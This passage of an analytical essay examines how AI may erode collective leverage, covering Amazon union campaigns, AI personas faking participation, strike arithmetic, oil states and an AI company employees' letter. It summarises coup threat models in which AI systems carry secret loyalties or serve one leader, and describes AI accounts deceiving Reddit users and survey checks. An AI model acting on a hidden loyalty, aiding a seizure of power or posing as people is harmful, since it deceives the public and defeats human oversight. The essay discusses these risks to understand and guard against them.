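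Amazon also made the job more bearable during the campaign. It enforced productivity quotas less strictly, stopped automatically firing workers who missed them, and sent more human resources staff to the warehouse floor. These changes gave workers less reason to want a union, though they did not make organizing harder. Amazon could reverse them after the vote.

In 2021, workers voted 1,798 to 738 against the union, with 5,867 eligible. A single vote can't show how people would have voted without the system, though Boguslaw takes the result as proof that the system was highly effective. The labor board ordered a second election, and the 2022 count was much closer, at 993 against and 875 for, with 416 disputed ballots left uncounted.

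Amazon denied that it had won the first vote through intimidation. It said that workers had heard far more criticism of Amazon from the union, politicians and the media than they had heard from the company. A spokesman also disputed a report by The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2022) on AI cameras at Amazon's warehouses, saying the reporters had picked "a handful of anecdotes to paint a misleading picture".

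*Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 142 documents about union campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University. In all three, it found technology that helped employers watch workers, keep them apart, spread anti-union messages and replace union labour. The researchers chose campaigns in which technology was already known to matter and did not look for employers' replies, and one of the researchers had helped organize the Boston University campaign. The study therefore shows what employers can do but not how often they do it or how well it works.

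Technology can also make organizing harder even when that isn't its purpose. Workers at Amazon's robotic warehouses in the UK told the research group Fairwork that they felt more isolated. People who rarely talk to each other at work have fewer chances to find out that they share a grievance.

### Fake participants

AI can also make it difficult to know how many people agree. Suppose a rent strike needs 700 of 1,000 tenants, and 750 names appear on an online pledge. If more than 50 are fake, the strike will fail. A tenant who thinks the strike will probably fail for this reason won't join, even if all 750 names are real. So the landlord may benefit even if tenants only suspect that names are fake.

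Governments and companies faked support long before they had capable AI. A 2017 study by King, Pan and Roberts estimated that the Chinese government fabricated about 448 million social media posts a year, mostly to distract people rather than argue with them. This required a great many human writers. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Kunst and colleagues, 2026) warns that a few people could now run thousands of AI personas that remember past conversations, adapt to each community and appear to have reached the same opinions independently. Unlike the accounts in the coordination hubs described earlier, these personas would not each have a real supporter behind them.

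Such personas can already pass as people. In an experiment that became public in 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich had AI accounts post more than 1,700 comments in a Reddit debating forum over several months, without telling its members. The moderators learned of it only when the researchers told them.

Opinion surveys are also vulnerable to fake answers from AI. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that passed 99.8 percent of standard attention checks. He calculated that 10 to 52 fake answers would have been enough to change which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election.

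These results show that fakes are hard to detect, but not that they have stopped a real movement. Groups can protect themselves by meeting in person or checking people's identities, but a hostile employer or government could use a list of verified members to punish them. A trusted outsider, such as a union or an election agency, can reduce this risk by checking who is eligible and publishing only the total.

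Fake participants can also make people overconfident that others will join. Someone who wanted a protest to fail could exaggerate its support so that the first few people turned up without the crowd they expected. Heitzig and Potham's warning about AI that manipulates what people believe about each other therefore also applies to people who use AI to do this.

### When the target no longer needs the people refusing

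A strike works because the employer needs the work. Suppose the employer of the ten workers gives in only if fewer than four workers' worth of work gets done. Without AI, at least seven workers must strike to make him give in. If AI can do one worker's job, at least eight must strike. The table assumes that each worker has a 90 percent chance of striking.

| Jobs AI can do | Strikers needed | Chance that the strike succeeds | Coleman's power to act |
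|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 99% | 0.172 |
| 1 | 8 | 93% | 0.055 |
| 2 | 9 | 74% | 0.011 |
| 3 | 10 | 35% | 0.001 |
| 4 | no number is enough | 0% | 0 |

The workers are equally well organized in every row, but their leverage, the loss they can cause by withholding their work, keeps shrinking. The employer can be safe from a strike without replacing all ten. Partial automation also makes coordination harder, because fewer workers can defect before the strike fails.

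Coleman's measure falls with each row, but the workers' empowerment over wages, calculated for an ordinary working day, sums to 0 bits in every row.

The evidence on whether automation has weakened workers in practice is mixed. In *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (2024), the economists Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu model how the threat of automation alone can hold down wages, because employers can credibly claim to have an alternative. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (2025), by Agnolin, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, finds that industrial robots reduced union membership in Western Europe. But membership is only a rough measure of workers' bargaining power, and those robots did mostly factory work.

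Recent strikes show that employers can't always use AI or automation in place of workers. When graduate workers at Boston University went on strike in 2024, a dean suggested that teachers use generative AI to give feedback on assignments. The university later said it did not believe AI could replace the strikers. The strike lasted about seven months and ended with the union's first contract. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in autumn 2024. The contract they ratified in 2025 gave them raises of about 62 percent over six years and limited automation.

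Video game companies can use AI replicas of performers' voices and movements, which could let them keep producing a striker's performances without her. In 2025, performers won the right to suspend their consent to new material made with these replicas during a strike.

These cases probably make workers look stronger than most of them are. People seldom strike if they expect their employer to manage without them, so a list of strikes leaves out many workers who have already lost their leverage.

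### Soldiers, taxpayers and oil revenue

Governments also need people's cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even a dictatorship needs people to pay taxes, run offices and staff the police and army. A government that mistreats its security forces, or the part of the population they come from, risks a coup or a revolt that those forces do nothing to stop. Soldiers can also refuse particular orders, as Soviet special forces did when they declined to storm the Russian parliament during the failed coup of August 1991.

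AI could weaken both limits by doing the work of soldiers and police. Chinese police forces still depend on people, but there are early signs that AI is reducing how many they need. Beraja and colleagues found that these forces hired fewer people a year after buying facial-recognition AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. Language models are now taking over some of the work of coordinating police units, according to *O estado de vigilância impulsionado por IA da China* (2026), a translated Journal of Democracy article.

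*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers how a few people could use such systems to seize power. People who plot a coup normally have a coordination problem of their own, because they need many officers and officials to join and any of them might inform on the plot. AI systems that obey one leader would not need persuading. Davidson and colleagues describe three main dangers:

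- Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI that is loyal only to them.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that others then use in government or the military.
- A small group could have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at planning, persuasion or cyberattacks.

Kulveit and colleagues are more worried about a gradual, unplanned loss of human influence. Both arguments depend on AI that can replace people in most of the jobs that keep a government running, so they are much more convincing about a future with such AI than about governments today.

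Oil-funded governments are a partial comparison. They have less need to tax their citizens, and so less need to bargain with them. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, suggest that governments funded by taxes on AI could similarly lose their reason to look after people. They go too far when they say that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both countries have used oil money to provide public jobs and services, though their citizens have little say in how they are governed.

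Researchers also disagree about how much oil itself contributes to authoritarian rule. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and concluded in 2011 that oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that oil did have this effect after governments took control of their oil industries in the 1970s.

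Oil states still have to worry about unrest. Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new spending in 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world. A government with automated security forces might have less reason to spend this way. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on its people's work, although Norway still taxes its citizens heavily.

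### Votes, legal rights and new choke points

One reply to the argument about lost leverage is that many rights don't depend on work. Retired people cannot strike, but they have considerable political influence because they vote. A worker whom AI could replace can still vote, sue her employer and join a political party.

But somebody has to enforce these rights. In June 2026, a judge found that Amazon had broken federal law by refusing to recognize a union and ordered it to bargain with the Teamsters (Dent, 2026, *Amazon ordered to bargain with Teamsters*). Amazon is fighting a separate order to bargain with workers on Staten Island who voted for a union in 2022. More than four years after the vote, that case was still before an appeals court (Law360, *NLRB Says Amazon's Union Vote Challenges Fall Short*).

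The people who enforce a right can also change. Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* reports that new appointments in August 2026 prepared the labor board to reconsider rulings that favoured unions. In December, OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia* described student workers who gave up their union petition while the 2016 decision protecting such workers was at risk. Legal rights can therefore last for a time after their holders lose leverage, but they are more secure if the holders can still impose consequences on anyone who takes them away.

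Another reply is that automation creates new choke points. An employer who replaces ten workers with AI depends instead on electricity, data centres, chips and the people who maintain them. These people may have more leverage than the workers they replace, and by Olson's argument they are easier to organize because they are a small group. But their interests may differ from everyone else's. A technician who can shut down a data centre might use that power to get a raise for herself rather than to protect other people's jobs.

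### The AI company employees' letter

Employees of AI companies are an important example because the companies still need them to develop new systems. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 of them published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Many people inside the industry signed the letter, so each employee could see how many others shared the concern. Some of what they wanted gained powerful supporters in the following months. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. In November, Amodei proposed a law that would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers could use a much stronger model to help build the next one.

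It isn't clear how much of this the letter caused, since the executives had reasons of their own. Amodei's plan was still a proposal in early December, and an adviser to President Trump had called it "regulatory capture". Signing a letter also doesn't withhold any work by itself. The companies learned what employees thought, but not how many would stop work if nothing changed.

OpenAI employees used their leverage more directly in November 2023, after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Altman returned within days. They shared one employer and a simple demand, and Microsoft had offered them jobs, so they could easily have followed through. The signers of the 2026 letter worked for competing companies and wanted governments to act. If one company's employees had walked out,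 its rivals could have carried on.

Their leverage may also be temporary. They are helping to develop AI that can do AI research, and the more of that work it does, the less their employers will need them. This gives them a reason to ask for public rules now rather than rely on their employers' promises.

### Why people with temporary power seek lasting institutions

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use a similar idea to argue that European elites extended the vote to more people in order to prevent revolution. Citizens are sometimes organized well enough to overthrow their rulers, but only temporarily. The rulers may promise to share their wealth, but the citizens know that the rulers will have little reason to keep the promise once the danger is over. Extending the vote is more credible because it gives citizens power in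 later years, when they are no longer organized.

Suppose each citizen could expect an average of $4,000 a year after a revolution. In years when citizens are organized, the rulers can pay them up to $10,000 each to stay home. In other years the rulers pay nothing. The table compares two countries, ignoring that people usually value money more if they get it sooner.

| How often citizens can organize | Average yearly value of payments | Better than revolution? |
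|---|---|---|
| One year in two | $5,000 | yes |
| One year in ten | $1,000 | no |

In the first country, the rulers can avoid revolution with payments alone, because citizens will soon be able to threaten them again. In the second country, payments are not enough, so the rulers must offer something lasting. Voting rights worth $5,000 a year to each citizen would prevent a revolution. A group that can rarely organize may therefore gain a lasting institution that a better-organized group does not. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, with its strong socialist movement, introduced social insurance before full democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote.

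Some direct evidence supports part of this account. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck studied the riots across rural England in 1830 and 1831 and found that places with more riots nearby elected more politicians who supported reform, shortly before the 1832 Reform Act extended the vote. Other economists have argued that elites sometimes extended the vote for their own benefit, for example to get governments to spend more on public services and less on favours. Each explanation could be right for some countries.

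The Bessemer campaign shows the problem with promises on a smaller scale. Amazon relaxed its quotas while workers were deciding whether to form a union, but nothing obliged it to keep them relaxed. A union contract could have required that, and the workers would not have had to organize a new campaign each time the quotas changed.

If AI is likely to make organizing harder or refusals less effective, people have a reason to seek lasting protections while they can still put pressure on rulers. But rulers may try to hold out if they expect the pressure to pass quickly, and any institutions people win can later fail if nobody can defend them. The most useful protections would keep working even when strikes and refusals no longer do. For example, Davidson and colleagues propose that AI systems in government and the military should refuse to help with a coup, that independent experts should check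 them for secret loyalties, and that no single person should control them.
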